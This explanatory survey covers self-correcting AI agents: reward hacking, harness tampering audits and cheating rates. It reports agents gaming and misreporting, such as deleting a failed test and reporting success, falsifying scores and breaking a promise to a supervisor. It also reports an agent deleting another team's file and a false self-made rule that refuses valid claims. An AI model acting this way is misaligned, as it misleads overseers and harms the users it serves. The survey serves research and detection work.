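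Several newer methods look for warning signs or vary the questions. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks, for each problem, the share of samples that back the leading answer and how often that answer has recently changed. *Co-rewarding* (2025) rephrases the questions, and its votes stayed accurate in runs where the accuracy of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. Rahman and colleagues instead trained a Llama model on worked reasoning before the reinforcement learning. The model then improved under majority voting, which it had not done before, and further general training on maths text made the gain larger.

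### Scores that rise under random rewards

A higher score after self-training does not prove that the model learned anything from the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, describes an experiment that rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points under correct rewards, so correct rewards added only 7.7 points more than random ones. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse with random rewards, and most of the benefit disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

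One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the exact text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%. Formatting may also explain part of the gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's question begins and ends, made the untrained Qwen model much less accurate. Much of the apparent learning only restored the accuracy the model had without the template. Details of the training algorithm may also amplify habits the model already has. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies differ in prompts, algorithms and models.

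*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) took this further by replacing the questions themselves with random tokens. An early version of OLMo-2 answered 20.5% of held-out maths questions correctly before training. After 500 steps with random rewards, its accuracy reached 68.5% in the best run when the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem. Other random runs did less well. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had.

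Bringing out a hidden ability may be worth the effort, but the resulting gain doesn't prove that the agent's verdicts were correct. A second run with random rewards, on the same tasks and for the same number of steps, would show how much of the gain comes from the verdicts. The test questions should also be newer than the model.

### Letting the environment decide who succeeded

Reflection can help training when something outside the model decides whether the task succeeded. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, trained agents on ALFWorld, WebShop and two puzzle games. The environment reports success or failure. After each attempt the agent also writes a lesson for its memory and estimates how much of the task it completed, as a score φ between 0 and 1. It earns an extra reward of

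max(0, φ − Φ)

where Φ is the highest success rate that any earlier group of attempts at that task reached. If the best group succeeded in two of eight attempts, Φ is 0.25. A failed attempt that the agent judges 60% complete then earns 0.35, and one it judges 20% complete earns nothing. The agent could inflate φ, but the environment limits what that can bring. Once a whole group succeeds, Φ is 1 and the extra reward disappears.

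The researchers tested two versions. In one, the reflecting model is told the real outcome before it writes. In the other, it predicts the outcome and is rewarded when the prediction is correct. The table compares both with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, which here used only the environment's verdicts. All three started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Benchmark | GRPO | Reflection told the outcome | Reflection trained to predict the outcome |
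|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.3% | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| WebShop | 66.9% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 11.2% | 32.6% | 38.3% |
| MineSweeper | 39.3% | 47.9% | 48.2% |

Part of the gain came without reflection, as changing how GRPO counted rewards over the steps of a task was enough to raise its WebShop score from 66.9% to 74.7%. Adding the self-assessed progress reward raised the score to 79.7%, while a version that used real success instead of the self-assessment reached 75.0%. The evidence that the agent's own estimates help is only moderate, because each figure averages just three runs and the runs varied by about three points.

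The lessons were less dependable. Adding lessons chosen only for task similarity lowered the WebShop score from 74.7% to 70.1%. The score rose to 78.6% when the system also favoured lessons that had accompanied success and tried ones it had rarely used. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found invented content in 8.8% of the lessons from failures and 15.1% of those from successes. Showing the model a success and a failure side by side lowered these rates to 3.8% and 11.9%. The prediction reward doesn't test the lessons, so a model can earn it by correctly predicting a failure that it explains wrongly.

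Reflection also needs to improve as the agent does. Without training, its accuracy fell steadily as the agent improved, while the accuracy of trained reflection dipped early and then recovered. By the end, most of the benefit was in the weights, since the version with trained reflection still solved 77.1% of WebShop tasks with the memory switched off. Deleting a false lesson from memory at that stage might therefore change very little.

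### Learning what the grader wants

An outside grader does not guarantee that a model learns the intended lesson. A model can learn to do the task well or to satisfy its grader, and its behavior is the same either way as long as the grader rewards good work. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed models' beliefs about the grader. They used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

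They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped the preferences. For a given style, the measure was

grader gap = how often the model uses the style when the grader prefers it − how often it uses the style when the other party prefers it

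On average over 14 coding tests, the gap grew from the early versions to the late ones. Gaps that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

The same method gave a clearer result for honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then do a coding task that required it. The late version broke its promise in 87% of runs after reading documents that said the grader rewards finishing the task, and in 9% after reading documents that said it rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the gap between its two figures came from the honesty documents making it more honest.

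Højmark and colleagues also measured models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for higher scores. That training raised gpt-oss-120b's average grader gap from 33 to 86 points, but Kimi K2.5's only from 2 to 15.

The result suggests that an agent rewarded in training for finding errors could learn to report whatever errors it expects the reviewer to accept. It does not measure what happens in a self-correction loop, because the grades did not come from the model itself and o3 is an old model.

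### When a self-generated reward adds information

A model's verdict is most useful when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Shafayat and colleagues call this difference in difficulty a generation-verification gap. The gap is large for the logic puzzle SAT, but there is none in the taxi case, because the agent needs the expenses policy both to avoid the mistake and to recognise it.

The model's mistakes must also differ from one attempt to the next. In the board-game experiment, GLM-5.1 invented the same rule violation in almost every attempt, so a majority vote would have rewarded that error. The vote would have discarded DeepSeek-V4-Pro's invented violation, which appeared only once. Before training, a builder can estimate how often a wrong verdict would win the vote by sampling many verdicts on a few cases with known answers. They should also check whether wrong verdicts on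 different cases share a cause, because errors that do will not cancel out in a large batch.

Finally, training has to include some real outcomes, even if they cover only part of the work. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to simulate an agent's environment, found that a model could raise a judge's scores by inserting praise for its own output. The paper used fixed rules, which no judge could influence, to set part of the reward. For the expense agent, bank records and audited claims could serve the same purpose.

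A builder should save a copy of the weights before each round of training. Afterwards, they should keep the list of examples with the reward each received. If the agent later starts refusing return fares, the builder can search the list for taxi claims, correct the rewards and train again from the saved copy.

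## Telling false signals apart from reward hacking

A model that trains on its own votes can raise its reward while its answers get worse, which most researchers would call reward hacking. The taxi rule also makes an agent worse, but it came from misreading two receipts rather than from gaming a score. Builders need to tell these cases apart because they require different fixes. Better evidence would have prevented the taxi rule, while reward hacking requires a better score or one that the agent cannot alter.

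### A definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a proxy reward, which the builder measures, with the true reward, which reflects what the builder wants. A policy, written π, is a complete way of behaving. Its return, J(π), is the total reward it earns on average. With J₁ for the proxy and J₂ for the true reward, the two are hackable if the agent has any two policies π and π′ such that

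J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable with respect to the true reward if some change of behaviour raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, and unhackable otherwise.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the robot earns a point only for the attic. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen then scores 0 and is worth 2, while cleaning only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1. If the robot switches from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic, it raises its score and halves the value of its work. If it earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, it can't raise its score by doing less valuable work. It can still skip the kitchen without losing points, but the definition ignores changes in behavior that don't change the score.

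Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent may choose among all randomised policies, two rewards are hackable unless one is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. With a finite set of policies, some less trivial unhackable pairs of rewards always exist. The definition covers what could happen, so a particular agent may never exploit a hackable score.

Many researchers use "reward hacking" more loosely. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) counts any effective but unintended way of obtaining reward, whether or not the true return falls. Sometimes the scoring rule is flawed, and the builder has to change what it rewards. In other cases the rule is reasonable, but the environment has a gap to close, such as a bug. The looser sense suits self-correction loops better, because a change that only raises the score still misleads anyone who relies on that score.

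### Does a phantom guardrail qualify?

In the board-game experiment, π is the agent without the castling guard and π′ is the agent with it. Both had a perfect score on the legal games, so the definition does not apply. Wang and colleagues add that the guard blocked no legal move, so the true return did not fall either. They conclude that a phantom guardrail is not reward hacking.

The conclusion that the mistake was not reward hacking is right under both the strict and the loose definition. Every possible set of guards scored 12 out of 12 on legal games, and a constant score can't be hacked, whatever the true reward is. Even a guard that blocked every legal move would have kept the perfect score. A builder can therefore conclude that the score didn't drive the mistake, but the mistake may still be harmful.

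Wang and colleagues also name drawbacks that their measure of true return leaves out. A phantom guardrail takes time to run, gives the harness more parts that can fail, and makes the harness less specific to the failures that really occur. If the measure included these drawbacks and each phantom guardrail lowered the true return by c, ten would lower it by 10c without changing the score. This would still not be reward hacking, because the definition requires the score to rise.

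Counting the cost can change the answer when some failures are real. Suppose one useful fix repairs 2 of 12 games, and each phantom guardrail costs as much as half a game. A bundle of the fix and m phantom guardrails raises the score by 2 games and changes the true return by

2 − 0.5m

In this invented example, five phantom guardrails lower the true return by half a game while raising the score by two. The bundle then meets the formal definition of reward hacking, even though every guard may have come from an honest mistake. In the actual experiment, the bundles that got through contained one castling guard, and nobody measured its ongoing effect on the true return.

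A builder can make the score reflect the drawback of adding guards by subtracting a small penalty for each one, say 0.01. A phantom guardrail would then lower the score, so even a rule that accepts any change that doesn't lower the score would reject it. A fix that repairs one game in 12 would still be accepted because it gains 0.083. The penalty would also rule out sensible precautions against failures that don't occur in the test games, so safeguards against rare but serious harm need an exemption that a person approves.

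### One false rule and three kinds of score

Whether a mistake counts as reward hacking depends on both the mistake and the score. The taxi rule can relate to a score in three ways. Suppose the expense agent handled 20 claims on Monday, all correctly.

If the company's test claims include no return fares, the rule doesn't change the agent's score. It is then an honest mistake, like the castling guard, although it will do harm in real work.

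Now suppose the company scores the agent by the share of claims with no suspected duplicate payment, and a model flags the suspected duplicates. On Monday's claims, the model flags one taxi payment, so the score is 95%. With the rule in force, the agent doesn't make the second payment, and the score rises to 100%. But the share of claims the agent handles correctly falls from 100% to 95%. This meets the formal definition of reward hacking. The agent may not have drafted the rule to raise the score, but the loop keeps the rule because the score rose.

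Finally, the agent might edit the program that counts the results so that it records every refused claim as correct, which falsely raises the score. Skalse and colleagues treat this kind of tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and they consider the line between tampering and other hacking somewhat imprecise. A single edit doesn't have to lower the true return, so it can fall outside the strict definition. But it makes the score hackable, because the agent can then get worse in any way and still record a good result.

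Asking the agent what it intended is a poor way to distinguish these cases. According to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that models did not always admit to breaking the rules of a test, and that reading their written reasoning missed some violations. The institute cautions that cheating does not imply a humanlike intention to deceive. Comparing the change, the score and the real outcome does not require knowing what the agent intended.

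### How a falsified score spoils later corrections

After an honest mistake, the score still works, so a later test that includes return fares can show that the taxi rule is wrong. If a flawed score rewarded the mistake, the builder can correct the scoring rule and rescore the old runs. If the score was falsified, the loop has no reliable way to judge anything that follows.

Suppose an edit makes the harness record perfect accuracy no matter how the agent performs. Every later change will then appear to make no difference. A rule that accepts any change that doesn't lower accuracy will accept them all, even harmful ones, and a rule that requires improvement will reject even good changes. The agent also stops seeing its failures and may save failed runs as examples of success.

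Partial falsification is harder to notice. If an edit makes a share t of the tasks pass automatically, then on average

recorded effect of a later change = (1 − t) × real effect

With t at 80%, a change that breaks one task in ten lowers the recorded score by only 2 points, which could easily be mistaken for chance. Removing the edit corrects future scores but does not undo decisions the loop has already made. The builder has to rescore the earlier runs from copies of the raw outputs that the agent could not access, then retest every correction accepted since the edit.

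A recorded cheat can lead other agents to cheat even after someone catches it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When Vaid changed only the label, from accepted to rejected, most agents still copied the cheat. Cheating also carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

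Vaid's agents read other agents' work, so the rates may differ for an agent that reads its own. Still, the result suggests that labelling a bad trace is not enough. The builder should archive it where the agent can't read it, as with a withdrawn rule.

### Auditing changes to the harness

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for falsifying edits in the public records of real systems. They count all the edits a system makes in one iteration as a single harness change, and they classify each case of tampering by where it occurs and what it violates.

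The place is one of five roles in the loop. Execution runs a new version of the agent, and evaluation turns its output into scores. Selection decides which versions to keep, recording stores the results, and propagation passes versions or memories on to later rounds. The violation is a failure to meet one of seven obligations:

| Obligation | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion that people draw from it |
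| Representational fidelity | The record matches what happened |
| Procedural integrity | The computation or decision follows its set procedure |
| Authorization and access | Actions stay within permitted limits |
| Protected artifacts and state | Protected files and data keep their proper contents |
| Provenance | Each result carries the right source, run and version |
| Completeness | Every required item is present |

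An edit that replaces a computed score with a better one before the harness saves it would belong under recording and representational fidelity.

Real harness changes have no verified labels, so the researchers planted edits in recorded changes from three systems. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the edits in pairs, in which one edit violated an obligation and the other served the same apparent purpose in the same place without violating one. The pairing was meant to stop an auditor from succeeding just by recognising Sol's style. It seems to have worked fairly well, since a simple word classifier reached only 56.2% accuracy, compared with 49.6% for random guessing. The final test set had 1,765 samples for judging a marked edit and 1,801 for finding tampering in a whole change.

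Strong models were good at judging a marked edit. Claude Opus 5 was right 90.4% of the time and the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna 89.6%. Finding the edit was harder:

| Auditor | Planted tampering found | Harmless planted edits wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.7% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% |
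| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% |

The trained Qwen model found nearly as much tampering as the best auditors, but it flagged almost everything. This is why a builder needs both columns.

Auditors have more trouble with complete records of an agent's work. Yang (2026), in the Chinese news report *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes a Meta test in which auditors had to identify the cheating commands in 169 traces from research agents. A trace contained 264 commands on average, and typically only one was a cheat. The best auditor, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missed cheats and false alarms. Some other models flagged many ordinary commands.

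### How many findings could be false alarms?

Wang, Zhang and Shao chose Luna to audit five systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine, ADAS, AFlow, HyperAgents and ScientistOne. ADAS and AFlow search for better agent designs and workflows, and HyperAgents also modifies the process that improves its agents. ScientistOne is an automated research system that edits its workspace but does not evolve its own harness. Luna reported tampering in all five systems, at rates from 18.3% to 84.6% of iterations.

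Luna's false-alarm rate of 6.3% applies to one harmless edit, whereas an iteration may contain many. If Luna misjudged each of m harmless edits independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in an iteration would be

1 − (1 − 0.063)ᵐ

With ten harmless edits, that is 48%. The last two columns of the table below show how many harmless edits per iteration it would take for false alarms alone to produce the whole reported rate, and how many findings those edits would generate.

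| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Harmless edits needed | Findings they would generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | About 29 | 1.8 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | About 20 | 1.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | About 15 | 1.0 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | About 5 | 0.3 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | About 3 | 0.2 |

False alarms alone could explain the AFlow and ScientistOne figures, since three to five edits per iteration would not be unusual. They explain the ADAS and HyperAgents figures less well. Random errors frequent enough to affect 84.6% of ADAS's iterations should have produced about 1.8 findings per iteration, but ADAS had only 1.12. The findings in those two systems seem to have a more regular cause, which could be real, recurring tampering or a harmless coding habit that Luna wrongly flags every time.

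Luna's false-alarm rate may be lower on ordinary edits than in the test, because the harmless planted edits were designed to resemble tampering. But it could also be higher, because the test counted false alarms only on planted edits and missed any elsewhere in a change. The share of Luna's flags that are correct also depends on how common tampering is, as it did for reviewers of failed runs. If one edit in ten were tampering, about 57% of the flags would be correct, but at one in a hundred, only 11% would be.

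A human check could settle much of this. Wang, Zhang and Shao inspected a sample of Luna's predictions by hand, but they put the details in a supplement, and the main paper does not report what share of the predictions they confirmed. Until someone publishes that share for each system, 84.6% is best read as the rate at which one model flagged concerns.

Even a correct finding does not establish cheating, because the classification deliberately does not depend on the model's intent or on whether the edit helped the agent. A logging change that accidentally dropped some failed runs would count as a breach of completeness. Luna also named the right role for only 40.2% of the planted tampering edits and the right obligation for 46.0%, counting edits it missed as errors. The paper's profiles of each system, such as the one attributing 59% of the HyperAgents findings to evaluation code, are therefore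 fairly weak evidence.

Flagged edits tended to last. The final best agents carried an average of 5.2 flagged edits in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and some dated from the first ten iterations of runs that lasted 80 to 100. Each version inherits its parent's code, including harmless edits, so an edit's survival doesn't show that it helped the agent get selected. It does mean that an early falsified score could have affected dozens of later decisions.

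### How often agents cheat now

Audits of harness changes give little evidence of how often an agent will cheat on ordinary work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures this more directly. In its tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios, and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

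The full range across 20 models is much wider. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are also wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences between models mean little.

According to Faisal, Gray Swan's idea of cheating goes beyond falsifying a score and includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. An agent could do that through carelessness, and it would then be rewarded for a mistake.

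Rates also depend heavily on the task. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, five models attempted to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one coding test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 coding sessions from real use. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete.

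A low rate can still matter in a long-running loop. An agent with a 0.8% chance of falsifying its score in each round would have a 55% chance of doing so at least once in 100 rounds. Gray Swan did not test agents that modify themselves, so their real rate per round could be quite different.

### Could rewarding corrections create mistakes?

In the examples so far, either the failure or the improvement was imaginary. In principle, a loop could also learn something harmful when both are real. *AI Mistake Seeding*, a speculative online essay, suggests that a model rewarded for corrections might learn to make easy mistakes so that it can fix them later. The essay compares this to the experience of the author's cousin, whose school had pupils write a draft, proofread it and correct it. The cousin's first draft contained too few errors, which led to a bad grade in the next step, so the cousin put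 typing errors into later drafts on purpose.

A simple sum shows what would have to be true. Suppose a correct answer earns r, a mistake costs s, and correcting an earlier mistake earns a bonus b. Two correct answers earn 2r. A planted mistake followed by its correction earns

(r − s) + (r + b) = 2r + b − s

A model gains from planting the mistake only if the bonus for correcting it exceeds the reward lost by making it, and if training gives credit for both steps. According to the essay, however, training usually rewards only the latest response, which would teach a model to correct mistakes it finds but not to create them.

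The essay suggests that an outer loop could supply the missing credit. Suppose a model writes the conversations for its next round of training, and the trainers keep its better-rated responses. If some of those responses contain small mistakes, the next round has more mistakes to correct, so a tendency to both make and correct them is rewarded more than before and could spread over many rounds. The author calls this "just a hypothesis" and reports no experiment in which a model planted mistakes.

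The usual checks in a self-correction loop would not catch an agent that makes errors to earn credit for repairing them. A verifier would confirm that the failure happened, a replay would confirm its cause, and the correction would work on new cases. The warning sign would be first-attempt errors and successful repairs rising together. A builder can remove most of the incentive by scoring the agent on its results and giving no credit for the number of failures it repairs.

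### Diagnosing a suspicious change

A builder can start by rescoring the saved outputs with a copy of the scorer that the agent could never edit. A mismatch suggests that the score or record was falsified. But rescoring won't catch an agent that has seen the answers, because its outputs still pass. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) distinguish these two problems in a benchmark of machine-learning tasks by running each attempt in a fresh workspace, tracking every edit, and logging which files the agent opens. The edits show tampering with the evaluator, and the file log shows access to hidden test data.

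*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating on programming problems: held-out tests, a model acting as judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and held-out tests added very little. This supports screening with a model first, then using a person or a rerun to settle the unclear cases.

The table assumes that the builder can run the agent both with and without the change.

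| What to inspect | Honest mistake with no gain | Mistake that the score rewards | Falsified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded score | Same with and without the change | Higher with the change | Higher with the change, or perfect every time |
| Saved outputs, rescored by an untouched scorer | Match the record | Match the record | Differ from the record, unless the agent had seen the answers |
| Real outcomes, checked independently | No better, and perhaps slower or worse | No better or worse, despite the higher score | No better or worse, despite the higher score |
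| The failure cited for the change | A verifier finds none, or the change does not fix it | The scorer reports one, but outside evidence may contradict it | May be real, and proves nothing about the edit |
| The lines that changed | How the agent does its work | How the agent does its work | How the harness runs, measures, records, selects or passes on results |
| File-access log | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual | May show changes to the scorer or access to hidden answers |
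| What to do | Remove the change and require a confirmed failure next time | Correct the score, then rescore old runs | Restore the harness, rescore from raw outputs, and retest every change accepted since |

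## Judging whether an agent learned from its failures

A score can mislead even when nobody has tampered with the scorer. Suppose the expense agent's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% over fifty self-corrections. The failures may have guided the agent to useful changes, or the agent may have made fifty fairly arbitrary changes and the acceptance rule kept the ones that happened to help. Part of the rise may not even be real, if some changes scored well only by chance when they were tested.

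What the builder should improve depends on which explanation is right. If failures guide the changes, better logs and diagnoses should speed up learning. If the improvement comes mostly from selecting among variants, generating more of them and testing them more accurately would help more, and the agent's stated reasons for its changes explain little.

### Three measurements of a change

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) proposes three measurements that compare a changed agent with its parent, the version before the change. Directedness is how much more often a change repairs the failure that prompted it (the target) than the parent's other failures. Spread is how much more often it repairs other failures in the target's category than failures in other categories. Net score change weighs all the repairs against the correct answers that the change breaks.

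Let Y be 1 if the changed agent succeeds on a task and 0 if it fails. For one change, the three measurements are

d = Y(target) − average Y over the parent's other failures

c = average Y over other failures in the target's category − average Y over failures in other categories

Δ = (failures repaired − correct answers broken) ÷ all tasks

Suppose the expense agent fails 11 of 50 test claims, including five in foreign currency. The loop shows the agent one of those five, the hotel bill, and the agent edits its code. It now gets the hotel bill and two other foreign claims right, but still fails the six domestic claims it failed before, and also fails one claim it used to get right.

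The change repaired the target and 2 of the 10 other failures, so d = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. It repaired 2 of the other 4 foreign failures and none of the 6 domestic ones, so c = 0.5. With three repairs and one breakage, Δ = 2 ÷ 50, or 4 points. Any single change might repair its target by luck, so the study averages each measurement over many changes. An acceptance rule based on the score uses only Δ.

### Why the target should be random

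If a loop targets the failures that look easiest, the agent will fix its targets more often than its other failures even if it ignores the feedback. Drawing the target at random from the parent's failures removes this problem. If the choice of target then has no influence on the change, the chance that the target gets repaired equals the share of the parent's failures that the change repairs.

In the example, that share is 3 of 11, or 27%. Adding up these shares over many changes gives the number of repaired targets to expect by chance, without estimating how hard each task is. The idea follows a 1943 experiment by Luria and Delbrück, who asked whether mutations in bacteria respond to the conditions that select them.

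The Darwin Gödel Machine suits this test well. When it works on a failed task, it picks that task at random from the parent's failures, and its public logs record the parent, the target and the result on each task. On SWE-bench it sometimes instead works on a goal its designers wrote, and the analysis excludes the resulting changes.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs show

The logs cover three versions of the system on two benchmarks and contain 145 changes that He could test. Of these, 12 repaired their target, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for targets and 11.6% for the parents' other failures. The difference of −3.3 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to +2.0, so there is no evidence that feedback helped or harmed repair of the target. In the main SWE-bench run, none of the 23 changes repaired its target.

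If feedback had raised the repair rate for targets by 10 percentage points, roughly doubling it, the test would have had a 96% chance of detecting the increase. The chance falls to 72% for a 6-point increase, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

The way the system passes on a failure may be part of the reason. The coding agent works from another model's proposal and never sees the failure. Early in the main run, three different failures from two code repositories led to the same proposal: let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. That is a sensible improvement for any coding agent, but it has little to do with the three bugs.

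Yet the best score in that run rose from 20% to 50%. To test whether selection alone could produce such a rise, the study simulated the SWE-bench runs with changes that had no effect on average. Individual changes could still help or harm, as in the real run, where a typical change fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. The simulation used the system's own rules for choosing parents and keeping variants.

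| SWE-bench run | Best score observed | Median best score in simulations | Middle 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.37 to 0.65 |
| The original agent makes every change | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.31 to 0.59 |
| Each working variant replaces the last, whatever its score | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 to 0.27 |

The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulation took its effect sizes from the same runs. The simulation shows that selection among changes with no average benefit could have produced these scores, but not that it did. A rise produced this way can still be a real improvement, since the final agent may well solve more tasks, but it wouldn't be evidence that the agent had learned from its failures.

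Self-editing seemed to help by giving selection more working agents to choose from. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the original agent made every change.

The feedback may still have been useful. The system's prompt called for general improvements, and a change that helps all failures equally has a directedness of zero. If one broken tool caused every failure, reading about any of them could reveal the fix, which would repair the others as often as the target. He argues that removing the cause of a failure should still repair that failure more often than a random one, unless all the failures share the cause. That seems right, but if a task has several obstacles and a change removes only one, the test would record no repair. The logs also come from a single system built on two old models, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

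### Repairing the target without improving the agent

Two controlled experiments in the same study did show directed changes. In the first, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, revised its instructions for answering 180 reasoning questions. Unlike the coding agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, it saw the question it had failed, its own response and the correct answer. Its revisions fixed 52% of the failures it had been shown and 27% of the others.

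But the revisions lowered the overall score by an average of 19 points. They repaired 28% of the failures but broke 31% of the correct answers, which were far more numerous. Many revisions rewrote a line that controlled the length and format of answers, so the model ran out of space or answered in a form the scorer did not accept.

The results were better when the researcher planted false rules in the instructions, which gave many failures a cause that the model could remove. Revisions then raised the score by 5.4 points on average. Even so, the model often misdiagnosed the failures. One planted rule required counts to be written in words, but the answer key used digits, so when the model answered "five", the scorer marked it wrong. None of the 12 revisions prompted by such failures undid the rule's effect. In six cases, the model attributed the failure to not following the rule, although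 it had followed it exactly.

The second experiment kept the target fixed and changed which failure the model saw. Qwen3-4B's repair rate on the target was 20.0 points higher (95% interval 8.5 to 31.8) when it saw the target itself instead of another failure in the same category. Phi-4-mini, another small model, gained 6.7 points, which could have been chance. An agent that wrote programs for a simulated shop did no better after seeing the target than after seeing a similar failure, probably because similar failures shared a cause.

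The table shows Qwen3-4B's results when it could rewrite all of its editable instructions. The last column covers 240 held-out questions.

| Failure shown to the model | Targets repaired | Change in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 60% | +1.3 points |
| Another failure in the same category | 47% | +1.4 points |
| A failure in a different category | 26% | +1.0 points |

Relevant feedback more than doubled the repair rate compared with feedback from another category, but held-out accuracy was almost the same with either. The held-out gains came from instructions with a planted false rule. With clean instructions, average accuracy fell slightly whichever failure the model saw. Longer loops of eight revisions gave a similar result, with gains of 13 to 15 points when there was a planted rule to remove and almost none otherwise. So a builder can't assume that an agent will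 do better on new work because it fixed the failure it was shown.

### Learning from the wrong answers

If correct feedback guides an agent's improvement, deliberately wrong feedback should make the agent worse. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly rewrite its instructions after seeing its answers beside the correct ones. The questions covered expert-level science, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operators. In some trials, they replaced the correct answers with wrong ones.

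Test accuracy didn't drop significantly on any of the three sets. Leaving the answers out altogether lowered accuracy on the logic puzzles, but only when the loop kept every rewrite without testing it. The researchers think the model mostly learned general habits that don't depend on any particular answer, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short. Training a model's weights with random rewards can also raise its scores.

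A false verdict produced one of the best prompts. The correct answer to part of a liar puzzle is occasionally "unknown", but the model gave that answer too often. A second model, acting as critic, wrongly judged that a puzzle with an "unknown" part had a definite solution. The loop turned this into an instruction that the puzzles always have definite answers. The instruction is false, but it improved accuracy because the model's "unknown" answers were usually wrong.

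The experiment used one model and could reliably detect only large drops. The trials that tested rewrites before keeping them had too few runs to detect even most large drops. Wrong feedback may matter more when a lesson depends on specific facts. An agent could learn to write shorter answers from a false verdict, but it is unlikely to learn a company's policy on card payments that way.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether an agent's notes must be relevant to its task to help. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) replaced an agent's saved notes with notes from a different task, which lowered its success rate by 11.5 points, almost as much as erasing them (14.1 points). But when *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested research agents, notes from an unrelated series of tasks led to about the same final gains as relevant notes for Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4,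 though relevant notes gave some models a better start.

Irrelevant text may also have no effect. *VibeMemBench* (2026) gave three coding models a short passage about dumplings, sunny weather and a sleeping cat in place of real experience, and none of them improved. Because results differ, builders have to test wrong feedback on their own agents.

### How luck inflates the best result

Selection can make useless changes look good. Suppose a builder tests ten changes that have no true effect, and chance moves each measured score change up or down with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. On average, the best of the ten will appear to gain

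3.3 × 1.54 ≈ 5.1 points

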